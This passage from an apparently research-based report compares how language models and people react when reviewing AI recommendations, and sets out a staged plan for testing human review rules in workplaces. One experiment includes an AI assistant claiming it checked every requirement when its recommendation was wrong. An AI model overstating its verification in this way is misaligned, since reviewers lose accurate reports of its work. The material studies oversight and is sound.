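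Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five language models 19 tasks in which an AI assistant recommended a restaurant. The models had to check the recommendation against several requirements, such as price and service, using excerpts from customer reviews. In half the cases the restaurant failed one requirement, and the screen always showed a review that revealed the failure. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work, from none to a detailed one claiming that it had checked every requirement.

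The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, however much the assistant claimed. But when the excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% without an account to 60% with the most detailed accounts. The criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58 while sensitivity (d') stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so the models flagged recommendations more readily but their ability to tell right from wrong changed little. Naming the restaurant beside each excerpt cut false alarms sharply, but false alarms still rose with more detailed accounts in three of the five models.

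People in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study responded in the opposite way, agreeing with the AI more when they saw its full reasoning and verdicts, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks differed, so the comparison is inexact, and Chen and colleagues tested no people. But an organisation that used language models to predict how reviewers would respond to seeing more of the AI's work could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

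The answer also depends on the model. Alibaba's Qwen model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most detailed one, while the rate for one of Anthropic's Claude models rose only from 22% to 30%. Running a model many times doesn't solve this, because each run is closer to asking the same person again than to recruiting another. The two Claude models changed their decision across three identical runs in only about 1% of cases. Three hundred runs of one model can therefore give a very precise result for that model without showing how others would behave.

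Lijo's AI reviewer also differed from people in how it decided what to check. Lijo told it to count 3 minutes for each figure it looked up in a company brief and 10 hours for each error it missed. Looking up all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of briefs. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or above it checked everything in all of them. In many of the briefs that it hardly checked, it had written out a comparison of these times.

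People seldom check as predictably as the model that served as the reviewer in Lijo's experiment. In the part that misled the model about the error rate, it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. People can look straight at an error and miss it, especially when errors are rare. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky spent less time on a statement when the AI was certain, but they didn't stop looking altogether. Because a model like Lijo's has no lapses of attention for a new rule to prevent, testing the rule on it could make a useful rule look worthless.

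Language models are more useful before the experiment starts. They can flag known answers that need rechecking, ambiguous instructions, and planted errors so obvious that every participant will find them.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The experiments on teachers, recruiters and doctors mostly varied the AI, its label or its advice. They didn't vary what reviewers were paid for, who looked first or whether reviewers had to give reasons, so they provide little evidence on whether review rules rank the same way among professionals as in the laboratory. An organisation that wants to adopt a rule from the laboratory has to run its own tests, starting with the cheapest.

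An experimenter can begin by running the same protocol on professionals and on the original kind of participant, with the same items, AI answers and instructions. A 6p bonus means less to a doctor than to a student, so a reasonable compromise is to set the bonus at the same share of each group's normal hourly earnings. On the earlier assumptions, the experimenter needs about 154 professionals under each rule to detect a ten-point rise in the detection rate. Showing that the rise is ten points larger or smaller among professionals than among students requires about 308 people per rule in each group, or 616 professionals in all. Few organisations can recruit that many, so most should aim only to estimate the effect on professionals.

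The experimenter should stop at this stage if the professionals' results rule out an improvement large enough to matter. With 154 people per rule, an estimated gain of two points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 9. That would be a good reason to drop a rule that is worthwhile only if it adds ten points, but not one that is worthwhile at five. She should also stop if the professionals dispute the known answers, because then she can't tell an error from a difference of opinion. If they catch nearly every error under both rules, she needs harder items to compare the rules.

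If a rule passes, the experimenter should then test it under a realistic workload. Reviewers use their normal software and work full shifts for several weeks, but on closed cases with established answers, so that no mistake reaches a customer. The AI should be wrong as often as it is in practice. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day at a 2% error rate will see about 40 errors in 20 working days. On the same assumptions, the experimenter needs about 85 reviewers per rule, because even a very long test can't average out the differences between people. Fewer would be enough if each reviewer worked under both rules in random order, but habits formed under the first rule might affect their work under the second.

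This stage can reveal problems that don't appear in a half-hour session. A rule should go no further if it raises detection in the first week but not in the fourth, if reviewers can follow it only by leaving cases unfinished, or if the extra false alarms outweigh the extra errors caught, using a ratio the organisation set beforehand. Reviewers who start pasting in the same justification or clicking through a required pause are following the rule in form only.

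The remaining option is a randomised trial in the workplace, with real cases and consequences. It usually makes sense to assign whole teams to a rule, because colleagues share advice and would notice if a teammate had a better bonus. If teams have ten members and the correlation between teammates' detection rates is 0.05, each rule then needs about 123 reviewers, or 13 teams, instead of 85. The organisation should tell staff about the trial because their pay and careers may depend on the rule, even though knowing about it may change how they work.

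Finding out which outputs were wrong is the hard part. At a 2% error rate, auditors would need to check about 19,250 random outputs per rule to find 385 errors, and they would need more than that because each person's decisions are correlated. The organisation can reduce this checking by mixing in closed cases with known answers, provided the software removes them before anyone acts on them. It should still audit a smaller random sample of live outputs to check that detection on the closed cases resembles detection on the live ones.

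Before the trial begins, the organisation should set a limit on harm and appoint someone outside the reviewing teams to stop the trial if either group exceeds it. The trial should also stop if too few teams follow their assigned rule to allow a meaningful comparison. A change to the AI needn't end the trial if both groups get it on the same day, but the results before and after should be analysed separately. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment responded differently to better and worse AI, so the rule that works better with the current model may not work better with the next. An organisation that adopts the better rule could keep a few randomly chosen teams on the old one for as long as it keeps updating the AI.
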